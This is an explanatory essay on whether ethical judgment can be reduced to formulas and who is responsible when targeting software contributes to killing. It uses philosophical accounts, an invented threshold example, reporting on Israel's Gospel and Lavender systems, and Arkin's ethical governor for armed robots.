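# Can ethical judgment be reduced to a formula? Moral responsibility when machines take part in decisions to kill

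## What a formula, a moral judgment and responsibility are

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether good moral judgment can be fully written out as rules. They call morality codifiable if a person with no moral insight could apply such rules and get the right answer. For most of its history the dispute made little practical difference, because people made the decisions whichever side was right. Armed forces now use software to find targets, rank them and in some cases attack them, so the dispute has become partly about what machines can do. If an engineer can encode the judgment that a particular killing is permissible, a machine can take over that judgment.

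Someone must still answer for a decision to kill that a machine helped make. When an attack kills the wrong person, the family and perhaps a court will want to know who did this and why, and it is far from obvious that the machine can answer for its part in the decision. The question of whether ethical judgment can be reduced to a formula therefore leads to a question about responsibility. But a better formula does not always make it easier to hold someone responsible. A nearly perfect formula might leave nobody fit to blame for its rare failures, while the people who relied on a hopeless one might plainly be to blame.

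A "moral judgment" can be a verdict, such as "this attack would be wrong", or the activity of reaching one by noticing what matters in a situation and weighing it. A pocket calculator gives the same sums as a schoolchild without (on most views) understanding arithmetic, and a machine might likewise match a good officer's verdicts without judging anything. Moral verdicts also depend on factual ones, such as whether the man on the roof is holding a rifle. A better camera might settle that question, but no camera could settle whether stopping him is worth the lives of the family downstairs.

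### Rules, calculations and learned functions

When people talk of reducing a judgment to a formula, they may mean a written rule, a calculation or a function that a computer has learned from examples. An objection to one of these often doesn't count against the others, so it helps to distinguish them.

A written rule joins a condition to a verdict, such as "do not attack hospitals" or "do not shoot people who are surrendering". Everyday morality has many such rules. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) names prohibitions on stealing, lying, promise-breaking and physically attacking people or their property. Written rules are attractive because anyone can read them and argue with them before anyone acts on them. The difficulty tends to be in interpreting the words. Somebody has to decide whether a man who has dropped his rifle but is still running counts as surrendering,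 and the rule may not settle the question.

A calculation puts numbers on the things that matter and combines them. The standard version is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. In Hooker's worked example, an act has a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of an outcome worth −3:

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−3) = 2 − 1.8 = 0.2

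The total is just above zero, so the act looks slightly better than an alternative worth nothing. Changing the −3 to −4 lowers the total to −0.4 and reverses the verdict. Nearly all the moral content entered before the arithmetic, when someone chose the +5 and the −3 and decided that both outcomes belonged on one scale.

Engineers produce a learned function by training a model on past cases, not by writing the function out by hand. Each case is labelled with the supposedly correct answer, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the labels well. The finished model takes a new case and returns a score, such as 0.83 for "this person is a combatant". Whoever deploys it picks a threshold, and a score above the threshold counts as a yes. The model is still a formula in the mathematician's sense, a fixed set of operations on an input. But a large model may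 contain billions of numbers, and a reader who inspected them would not find a list of reasons. Training also treats the labels as the standard of correctness, so if the people who labelled the cases tended to mistake farmers for fighters, a model that fits their labels well will repeat the mistake.

One system can contain all of these. It might use a learned function to estimate who is inside a building, a calculation to compare the expected deaths with the expected gain, and a written rule that excludes some buildings as targets regardless of the calculation's result.

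### What makes an act right, and how to find the right act

A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a way of finding out what to do. An old objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, rests on confusing the two.

In its classic form, consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if it produces at least as much net good as any alternative open to the agent. Critics object that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act for every person for all time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* replies that most consequentialists never proposed the principle as a way to make decisions. Jeremy Bentham, whose scheme for adding up pleasures and pains is perhaps the best-known attempt at moral arithmetic, did not expect anyone to use it before every judgment. The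 principle is meant to define which acts are right, whether or not the person acting can tell.

In Hooker's example, someone who walks to work wants a cheap bicycle to get there faster and has two models to choose from. The criterion is that the better purchase is the one with the higher expected value. But the difference between the two is probably small, and every working day spent on research means another forty-five minutes of walking. After months of comparison, the buyer would have lost more time than the better bicycle could ever save. A sensible buyer who fully accepts the criterion will therefore pick one fairly soon without trying to apply it.

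Hooker argues that the same goes for moral decisions, and for more reasons than the effort involved. People often do not know all their options, or how good, bad or probable the results of each would be. They make mistakes when they are in a hurry. They also underrate harms to others when they themselves stand to gain, and since everybody knows this, nobody could trust a neighbour who was willing to steal or break a promise whenever that seemed likely to bring better results. Hooker reports that virtually all consequentialists therefore recommend making moral decisions largely by common-sense rules.

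Some of those reasons may not apply to a computer, which need not be hurried or selfish. Ignorance still would, because a computer cannot multiply by a probability nobody has been able to estimate.

Hooker defines a moral decision procedure as a belief about how best to decide, together with a disposition to decide that way. For a machine, the procedure can be just a set of steps that takes a description of a situation and returns what to do, with no further judgment needed. A person can believe that a single true standard settles which attacks are right and still deny that any such set of steps could find them. It is also possible to trust a set of steps that usually picks out the right acts but includes nothing about what makes them right. Even where nobody applies the standard directly, people can use it to choose between decision procedures and to improve the one they have, as the Stanford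 Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

### Two rules of the law of war

Two legal rules, distinction and proportionality, come up in almost every argument about machines and targeting. Distinction allows an attacker to target only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the hostilities, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

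Suppose an enemy sniper is firing from the roof of a block of flats. Distinction allows an attack on the sniper but not one aimed at the residents. Whether the attacker may bring down the building to stop him depends on proportionality, which compares the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage. A commander can therefore break the rule and by luck kill no civilians, or respect it and kill several whom nobody had reason to think were there. The law doesn't set a number for how much civilian harm is "excessive". Distinction and proportionality are legal rules, and people may disagree about whether every attack that satisfies them is morally right.

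*Warfare* (2026), a short survey of autonomous weapons, lists both rules among the principles that a lawful weapons system must satisfy. It notes that people disagree about whether machines can satisfy them now or ever will.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after somebody activates it. *Warfare* ranks weapons by how much a person still does. A pistol needs a person "in the loop" because it fires only when somebody pulls the trigger. With a person "on the loop", the machine makes some of the decisions and the person can always step in. An "out-of-the-loop" weapon, such as a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a given area, selects and attacks targets by itself.

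At the upper end of this scale, *Warfare* concedes that the difference between having a person on the loop and out of the loop is mostly one of degree. A sentry gun that a commander can switch off, for example, sounds like a system with a person on the loop. *Warfare* classes the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as out-of-the-loop systems, even though both may allow for human control, because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far behind the machine's.

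A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or locates targets for people who then order the attack. The important difference between it and a weapon such as a sentry gun is where the last human choice falls. A commander who switches on a sentry gun has chosen a place and a time but no particular person to shoot. An officer who approves a name from a software-generated list has, at least formally, chosen that person. Both systems could use exactly the same learned function, so an argument about whether a formula can recognise a combatant applies to both, but an argument about who chose the victim may not apply to both.

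### Senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose scheme *Hart on Responsibility* examines, distinguished four senses of "responsible": role, causal, liability and capacity. Capacity, the background condition, means being the kind of agent whom others can hold responsible for anything at all, such as a normal adult but not a very young child. Arguments about killing with machines need somewhat finer distinctions than Hart's, which an invented hospital case illustrates.

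A nurse injects a patient with the contents of a vial labelled as a common painkiller. The manufacturer had filled the vial with something else, nobody on the ward could have known, and the patient dies.

The nurse is causally responsible because her injection caused the death, but saying so does not criticize her. A small child can cause an outcome, and so can an adult who flips a switch with no reason to expect the explosion that follows (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility*).

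She also had a role responsibility, the duties that come with being a nurse on that ward, such as reading the label and checking the dose, and she fulfilled them all. Role duties are one source of prospective responsibility, which is a duty, held before the event, to see that something does or does not happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a parent caring for a child and an employee doing her job. Prospective responsibility does not always require a role. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a person who sees someone drowning may have a responsibility to attempt a rescue simply because they are there.

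After the death, the nurse is answerable. The patient's family may rightly ask her what happened, and she would be wrong to walk off without answering. But they would have no grounds to blame her once they had heard the answer.

*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) works out this gap between answering and being to blame with the case of a driver who has damaged a neighbour's parked car. The neighbour should not blame the driver at once, but can expect an explanation. The driver might offer a justification, for instance that swerving into the car was the only way to avoid a small boy who had run into the road. Or the driver might offer an excuse: the steering failed, despite conscientious maintenance. Both replies admit "I did it" and deny "I am to blame for it". A driver who has nothing of the kind to offer, or who swerved to spare a snail, moves from answerable to blameworthy. On this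 account people must answer even for harm that they caused by faultless accident. (Philosophers do not all use "answerability" this way. Some tie it to what an act reveals about the agent's own evaluations.)

A person is legally liable when a court can impose a penalty or another burden on them, whether or not they are to blame. Under a British drugs act of 1964, someone who reasonably believed the powder in his pocket was baking powder was guilty of possession if it was a listed drug. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* calls that unjust, since he had done nothing to deserve condemnation. Conversely, someone who carelessly breaks a friend's vase deserves some blame but does not commit criminal damage under English law, because the offence requires at least recklessness.

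So the nurse is causally responsible for the death and answerable for it, but not blameworthy. Someone at the factory who skipped a check may be blameworthy, even if they never met the patient.

### Control and knowledge

Lack of knowledge clears the nurse of blame. In the traditional account, a person deserves blame for a harm only if she had control over what she did and knew, or could have been expected to know, what she was doing. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds these two conditions at the centre of Hart's thinking about responsibility and traces them back at least as far as Aristotle. If a running child knocks a visitor into the vase, the visitor is not to blame for breaking it, because he lacked control. Nor is he to blame if he breaks it by opening a door with no way of knowing that the owner has just put the vase behind it, because he lacked knowledge.

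Some accounts divide the conditions differently. In its discussion of computing, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. This splits control into influence over events and the absence of compulsion. Some philosophers reject the control condition. They hold that a person can be responsible for an act or attitude simply because it reflects their own judgments about what matters.

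The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates complications in the knowledge condition with the case of John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But he may be to blame for not knowing what it did if he never read a sign above it warning that it activates the treadmill, or if he threw away the instructions that came with his job there. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance does not excuse, at least not completely.

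"Knowledge" is also a slightly misleading name for the condition. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man poisons his wife with arsenic that he bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar instead. He correctly believed that it was arsenic but had too little evidence to know it, and he is as much to blame as if he had known.

An act can be wrong even if the person who did it deserves no blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and a freak accident kills the teenager on the way. Consequentialists who judge acts by their actual results have to say that Alice acted wrongly. Some accept this but add that she is blameless because she could not have foreseen the accident. Other consequentialists judge acts by the results a person could reasonably have expected, and they can say that she did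 nothing wrong.

When software comes between a person's action and a death, it can reduce both the person's control over what happens and their knowledge of it. Writers on technology use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a harm seems to warrant blame but nobody meets the conditions for it, and "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contributed that it is hard to say who was responsible for what.

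## Dividing a decision to kill into steps and finding the moral choices

An officer who approves an air strike usually acts near the end of a long process. Other people have already decided whose phones to monitor, what makes somebody a suspect, which suspects justify a strike and how many bystanders may die. Software can do much of the work between those decisions and the officer's approval. Going through the steps in order and asking whether each involves a question of fact or a moral choice helps show which ones a formula could take over.

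In an invented example, an army has a program that scores every phone user in a region from 0 to 100, according to how closely their phone records resemble those of known fighters. Headquarters lists everyone who scores above 80. One man scores 83 because he bought a phone that used to belong to a fighter. A second program estimates that a strike on his home would kill 4 civilian bystanders, and headquarters allows up to 5. An officer looks at the file for 40 seconds and approves the strike. The bomb kills the man and 6 other people, all of them civilians.

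### From phone records to a bomb

Collecting data involves moral choices, even though it looks like the most factual step. Whether one phone called another on a given day is a matter of fact, but people chose to monitor the whole population and chose what to record. The army in the example records calls but not second-hand sales, so the evidence that would have cleared the man never entered the process.

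To identify him as a combatant, the army needs to know whether he belongs to an armed group and what he does for it. It must also decide which activities count. A civilian who belongs to no armed group loses legal protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what is "direct". The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance says that a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part, but that one who drives it from a factory to a port does not. It is less clear whether a driver who takes it to a village ten miles behind the front does. A satellite trace could establish his route to the metre without settling this, because the answer depends partly on how much danger civilians should have to accept for helping their own side. If a learned function identifies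 combatants, the people who label its training cases answer that question when they choose the labels.

Nomination turns a suspect into a proposed target. In the example, this happens automatically at the threshold of 80. A commander could also leave known fighters off the list because he thinks killing a junior fighter isn't worth the danger to the man's neighbours.

The man's current location is again a matter of fact, though the army can easily get it wrong, but whether to attack him there is a choice. He may spend his days on an open road and his nights at home with his family. If a program sends an alert whenever a listed phone enters a home, the army will tend to attack homes. Whoever ordered such a program helped choose the place of attack, possibly without thinking of it as a choice.

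The number of people in the house also has a true answer, but when nobody knows it, the estimate of 4 depends on decisions about how to handle the uncertainty. If the program gives an average, a strike with an estimate of 4 may quite often kill 5 or 6. A designer more worried about underestimating could make it give a figure that the real toll would exceed only one time in twenty. The method of counting matters too. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, a second-hand account of a Washington Post investigation, describes how Israeli forces assessed whether to bomb 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software compared the number of active phones in the area with the estimated population, and gave the go-ahead if less than 25% of the people seemed to be there. Anonymous soldiers said that it did not account for switched-off phones, poor signal or children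 who had no phone.

The next step is to weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage and judge whether they are "excessive", the legal term. Two officers could agree that a strike will kill four neighbours and one junior fighter but disagree about whether that is excessive, even with no more facts to find. In the example, nobody makes this judgment for this man. Headquarters made it in advance when it set the limit at 5 (whether anyone can justify such a limit is a separate question), and the program only checks that the four expected neighbour deaths do not exceed that limit.

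The approval step raises the question of how much checking is feasible. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. (Israel and the United States have not ratified it, though both accept the principles of distinction and proportionality.) States have commonly understood "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The officer in the example spent 40 seconds on the review and could presumably have spent ten minutes on the phone's history. Whether the longer check was feasible in the legal sense, and so whether 40 seconds was enough, depends on what else the ten minutes were needed for and on how much delay an army should accept to avoid killing the wrong person.

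Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to take all "feasible" precautions when choosing a weapon. A smaller bomb might have spared the neighbours, but it might have cost more. The attacker must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent before the bomb falls that the target is not military, so somebody has to decide how long to keep checking.

Afterwards the army can try to assess whom it killed. That is a factual question, but someone has to decide how hard to investigate and how to record a body that nobody can identify. If the army records every listed person it kills as a combatant, it will count the death of the man with the second-hand phone as a success. It might even add his file to the training data as a confirmed case.

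Doubt tends to get lost as a file moves through these steps. The score of 83 left room for a mistake, but once the man is on the list, everyone at the later steps treats him as a fighter. The estimate of 4 covers only the bystanders, and the limit of 5 rests on the assumption that his death would bring some military advantage. If a quarter of the people on the list are civilians, a quarter of the planned strikes have little or no advantage to set against the deaths, and nobody at the weighing stage is looking at that error rate.

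### Why a threshold is a moral choice

Philosophers of science have long argued that a setting like the threshold of 80 can't be purely technical, even if an engineer types it in. Richard Rudner pointed out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

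Suppose the region in the example has 1,000,000 people and 30,000 of them are combatants. With the threshold at 80, the program correctly flags 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At a stricter threshold of 90, it correctly flags 60% of the combatants and wrongly flags 0.3% of everyone else.

| | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants listed | 27,000 | 18,000 |
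| Civilians listed | 9,700 | 2,910 |
| Total on the list | 36,700 | 20,910 |
| Civilians as a share of the list | 26% | 14% |
| Combatants missed | 3,000 | 12,000 |

More than a quarter of the people on the looser list should not be there, even with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This region has about 32 civilians for every combatant, so 1% of the civilians is a large group. The stricter list leaves out the man who scored 83. It also leaves out 9,000 combatants whom the looser list would have caught.

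The phone records cannot show which threshold is right. Lowering it from 90 to 80 adds 9,000 combatants and 6,790 civilians to the list. The lower threshold is better only if wrongly listing a civilian is less than about 1.3 times as bad as missing a combatant (9,000 divided by 6,790). Someone who thinks it is more than about 6.2 times as bad (18,000 divided by 2,910) should prefer having no list to either of these. These sums leave out the bystanders who would die alongside each listed person, and counting them would favour a shorter list.

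A better program would make fewer errors of one kind for the same number of the other. But as long as some civilians score higher than some combatants, someone has to decide how many of one error to accept to avoid the other. Additional Protocol I provides that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, which is a reason for a high threshold. The rule doesn't supply a number, though, because some doubt remains about almost everyone.

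The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide how to act on them. In targeting, engineers would hand over the scores and a commander would set the threshold. This division of labour seems sensible, but it leaves the moral choice to the commander. Somebody would also have to check the scores against known cases before using them as probabilities. Without that check, a score of 83 is only a position on the program's scale and doesn't mean that the man is 83% likely to be a fighter.

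Engineers make similar choices before a targeting program produces any score. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), discusses pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers in research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who tends to call borderline slides tumours may make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, while one with the opposite habit could leave the public exposed to it. People who label training cases for a targeting program also face borderline cases, such as a policeman employed by an armed group's government or a man who left the group two years ago.

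### The systems that Israel used in Gaza

The best documented real process of this kind is the one Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from two investigations that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call.

The first, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in November 2023 and drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. It described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said in an interview that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the machine produced 100 in one day. Great Reporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures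 are for proposed targets, not air strikes. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that the Gospel had helped to identify enemy combatants and equipment rapidly while reducing civilian casualties.

Five of the sources told +972 Magazine that the file on a private home included the number of civilians an attack might kill. One said that when the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", they could attack every target whose file listed five or fewer. A security official who had worked on earlier operations recalled that strikes on houses marked with a 5 were not always approved in his time. The number seems to have been one consideration for the person approving a strike in those operations, but under the directive it was almost enough for approval by itself.

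The second investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), was based on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They described Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The main figures, and the Israeli military's answers to them, were these:

| | What the officers said | Basis | The military's answer |
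|---|---|---|---|
| People listed | As many as 37,000 | Four of the six officers | No such kill list exists |
| Errors | About 10% of the people marked | Officers' account of an internal check on several hundred names | The tools only assist officers, and AI does not incriminate anyone |
| Review time | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was male | A senior officer, "B.", describing his own practice | An analyst must examine every target independently |
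| Permitted civilian deaths | 15 or 20 for each junior militant | Two officers, who gave different numbers | The army assesses the expected harm and advantage of each attack individually |

The 10% is a share of the people on the list, like the 26% and 14% in the invented example, so it doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed. Ten per cent of 37,000 would be 3,700 people, but this assumes that the list stayed like the sample. B. said it didn't. On days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and the machine then brought in police officers and civil defence workers. A lower threshold will normally raise the share of errors.

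The check also depended on how the army defined a Hamas operative. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted as correct some cases that he would call mistakes. The 10% figure is also the officers' account of an internal assessment, and Great Reporter notes that it is not an independently audited error rate.

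In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with legal researcher Woodcock and computer scientist Rehak (2026), Rehak says that when aircraft were still available after the first targets had been hit, the military lowered the threshold until it had as many new targets as it wanted. If that is right, the practice is hard to defend on Rudner's argument, because the threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is, and having aircraft available doesn't make killing a civilian any less bad. But their paper relies on Abraham's reporting and work by the Associated Press, so it adds more legal and technical analysis than new evidence.

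Some of the officers defended the process. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander's file but not on a junior militant's, and that in war one accepts the margin of error. The second argument is a moral view about what counts as feasible. It might be correct for some wars and some margins of error, but the internal check of Lavender's accuracy could not have shown that.

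Other programs located people, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked listed individuals and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. The officers told +972 Magazine that the army attacked people at home partly because homes were easier to find automatically. They also described an error much like the one in the invented strike. A militant would give his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army would bomb that person in his house. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were like this. Listening for a male voice would not catch them if the new owner was also a man.

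The military gave its own account in June 2024. According to Great Reporter's summary, the Gospel pointed analysts to objects that might be connected to armed groups, and the analysts then had to investigate independently and get an authorised officer's approval. The military described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed in it did not establish that a person was a lawful target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, since in both of them software gathers the data before people become involved, but the accounts conflict over what those people did.

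+972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", speaking as head of the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described a system that learns from lists of known militants and looks for people who resemble them. He said his team would "rank the results and determine the threshold", but that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that the military had scored people and set a cut-off, but it does not show how long anyone spent on a file in October 2023.

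The officers' testimony about dates is also hard to reconcile. Approval to adopt Lavender's lists automatically was reportedly given about two weeks into the war. Yet one officer, "E.", said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another, "A.", said that the permissive casualty policy lasted for most of his service. B. recalled that the limit fell from 15 to 5 after the first week and later rose again. People in different units may have seen different things, or misremembered. The claim that fixed limits existed seems more reliable than any particular number or date.

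Later work has added some other kinds of evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the tools using official statements, interviews and media reports. It also used material that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, which included personal data of Gaza residents. Human Rights Watch warned, according to Great Reporter, that the precise inputs to Lavender were not fully accessible. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

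In 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, with 24 anonymous interviewees. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film includes no independent verification and that its makers did not ask the military to respond. The interviewees also speak about different subjects, so no single allegation has 24 witnesses. The film's most extreme figure, 500 expected civilian deaths in a planned strike on one Hamas operative, comes from a single person.

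## Writing moral rules that a machine can follow

The software in the hypothetical strike has very few moral rules beyond a threshold and a limit on bystander deaths. Philosophers and engineers have tried to write down many more, and some of their attempts have run on computers.

### Bentham's sums and Ross's duties

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce moral judgment to a calculation. He listed seven factors that determine how much a pleasure or pain counts. Four concern the sensation itself: how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Fecundity is the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. The pleasure of heavy drinking, for example, is impure because a hangover is likely to follow. Extent is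 the number of people affected. To judge an act, one adds up the pleasures it will bring each affected person, subtracts the pains, and totals the results for everyone.

In the mid-2000s the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, working with Chris Armen, turned a simplified version of Bentham's calculus into a program called Jeremy. For each possible act, the user entered how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person affected, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely that result was. Jeremy multiplied each rating by its likelihood, added up the results and recommended the act with the highest total. This is an expected-value sum, and most of its moral content lies in the pleasure ratings and likelihoods, which Bentham offered no way to measure.

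The calculus also treats everyone's pain alike. A wounded fighter's pain counts as much as that of a civilian wounded beside him, and the fact that the fighter had been shooting matters only if it affects later pleasures and pains. The law of war, however, treats the distinction between fighters and civilians as basic.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, repay kindness, distribute benefits fairly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming anyone. He called these "prima facie" duties, meaning that each one settles what a person should do unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if doing so lets them help the victims of a serious accident. Ross thought the duty not to harm was generally stronger than the duty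 to help, but he gave no formula for settling conflicts. He thought people had to judge each case by its details and could never be certain they had judged correctly.

The Andersons tried to learn the missing formula from examples. An early program, W.D., gave each duty a numerical weight and adjusted the weights when a trainer corrected its answers. A later one, MedEthEx, dealt with patients who refuse treatment. The carer must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, and each option was scored from −2 to 2 on how far it respected the patient's autonomy, avoided harm and did good. From a few cases on which ethicists agreed, the program learned how large the differences between these scores had to be for one option to win. Under the resulting rule, the carer should challenge a decision that is less than fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or sacrifice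 a great deal of good. For example, she should accept a patient's refusal of a life-saving antibiotic if the reason is a long-held religious belief, but try again if it is an irrational fear of medicine.

This is a real achievement on a small problem. The program found a short rule that anyone can read, without an ethicist dictating it. But it could apply the rule only after a person had decided that the patient's fear made the choice less than fully autonomous, and two experienced carers might disagree about that.

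### How the ethical governor works

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted rules that an armed robot could apply by itself during a mission. He and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. When the rest of the robot's system generates a command to attack, the governor either passes it on to the weapons or blocks it.

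*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) sets out each rule as a record with several fields. One field marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation. Another gives its origin, either the laws of war or the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may or must use force in a particular operation. A further field holds a condition that the software can evaluate. For the ban on attacking cultural property, the condition is that the system has identified a target near a cultural landmark.

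Arkin and colleagues wrote the governor's rules in ordinary predicate logic, in which a condition is either true or false of a target. They thought the laws of war and the rules of engagement were explicit enough for this. They thought deontic logic, a logic of duty with symbols for "it is obligatory that" and "it is forbidden that", would suit deeper reasoning in fields such as health care. Because the governor uses predicate logic, "prohibition" and "obligation" are just labels that determine what the program does when a condition is true.

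The governor considers an attack only if somebody has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. It then goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot holds fire, and may move to get a better view.
2. It evaluates every active prohibition. A single true one blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation that is true. If there isn't one, the robot holds fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
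4. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm within the amount allowed for that target. If it finds none, the robot holds fire.

Allowing a robot to fire only when it is obligated to is stricter than the law of war, which lets soldiers attack an enemy fighter without requiring them to. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, defend this rule partly because it makes responsibility easier to assign. If the robot fires only when a specific order requires it, one person wrote that order and another accepted it.

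For the weapon search, each target has a military-necessity rating from 1 to 5. The prototype used hypothetical limits on civilian harm: none allowed for a rating of 1, a low level for 2, medium for 3 and 4, and high for 5. The program starts with the weapon most effective against the target and tries the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target. It rejects any position that breaks a prohibition, for instance because the blast would reach a hospital, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm still exceeds what the rating allows, the program tries a less effective weapon.

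The search stops at the first weapon that passes, so it finds the least harmful way to use that weapon but never tries a smaller one that might kill fewer people. This falls short of the principle that Arkin and his colleagues took from the philosopher Michael Walzer, which requires soldiers to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible, not just to an acceptable level.

### A funeral and a convoy

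In one simulation, a drone found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery was inside a zone where the mission allowed attacks, and the drone proposed an attack because its default was to attack any enemy it had identified. The governor gathered the facts that the drone had identified the target, that the target was a group of soldiers inside the zone, and that it was close to a cultural landmark. These facts met the condition in the cultural-property rule, so the governor blocked the attack without checking the obligations and reported which rule had caused this.

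Arkin and colleagues based the scene loosely on a real event in 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The software reproduced a decision that people had already made, which is a sensible but easy first test.

Another simulation reached the stage of choosing a weapon. The drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy broke no prohibition, and the drone was obliged to attack enemy convoys. The program chose a guided bomb and a release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

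### What happens after a mistake, and who signs

After each strike, a component called the ethical adaptor compares the damage with the estimate. If the damage is significantly worse, the adaptor raises a number called "guilt", which never goes down during a mission unless an operator overrides it. (Arkin and his colleagues don't claim that the robot feels anything.) As the number passes a series of thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive.

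In their example, a bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building when the drone had predicted neither. With a weight of 1 for each civilian death, 50 for underestimating the deaths by one step and 25 for underestimating the damage by one step, and with everything scaled by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance, the sum was:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This disabled the bombs, and the drone carried on with missiles. Its next strike killed more civilians than predicted and brought the total to the maximum of 100, after which it could only observe.

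The two deaths contributed 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the damaged building contributed 18.75. A single friendly casualty has infinite weight and would have disabled everything at once. On a mission of high importance, the multiplier drops to 0.5, so the same deaths restrict the robot less. Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary placeholders, so it would be unfair to read them as a considered view of what a life is worth. But anyone who fielded the system would have to choose real weights, and nothing in the design helps with that choice.

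Before a mission, a "responsibility advisor" takes the operator through a series of screens. It checks the operator's identity and training, then shows each obligation to use force in plain language for the operator to accept one at a time. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission. Two authorised people must agree before the robot can fire against a prohibition, and the system would report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing.

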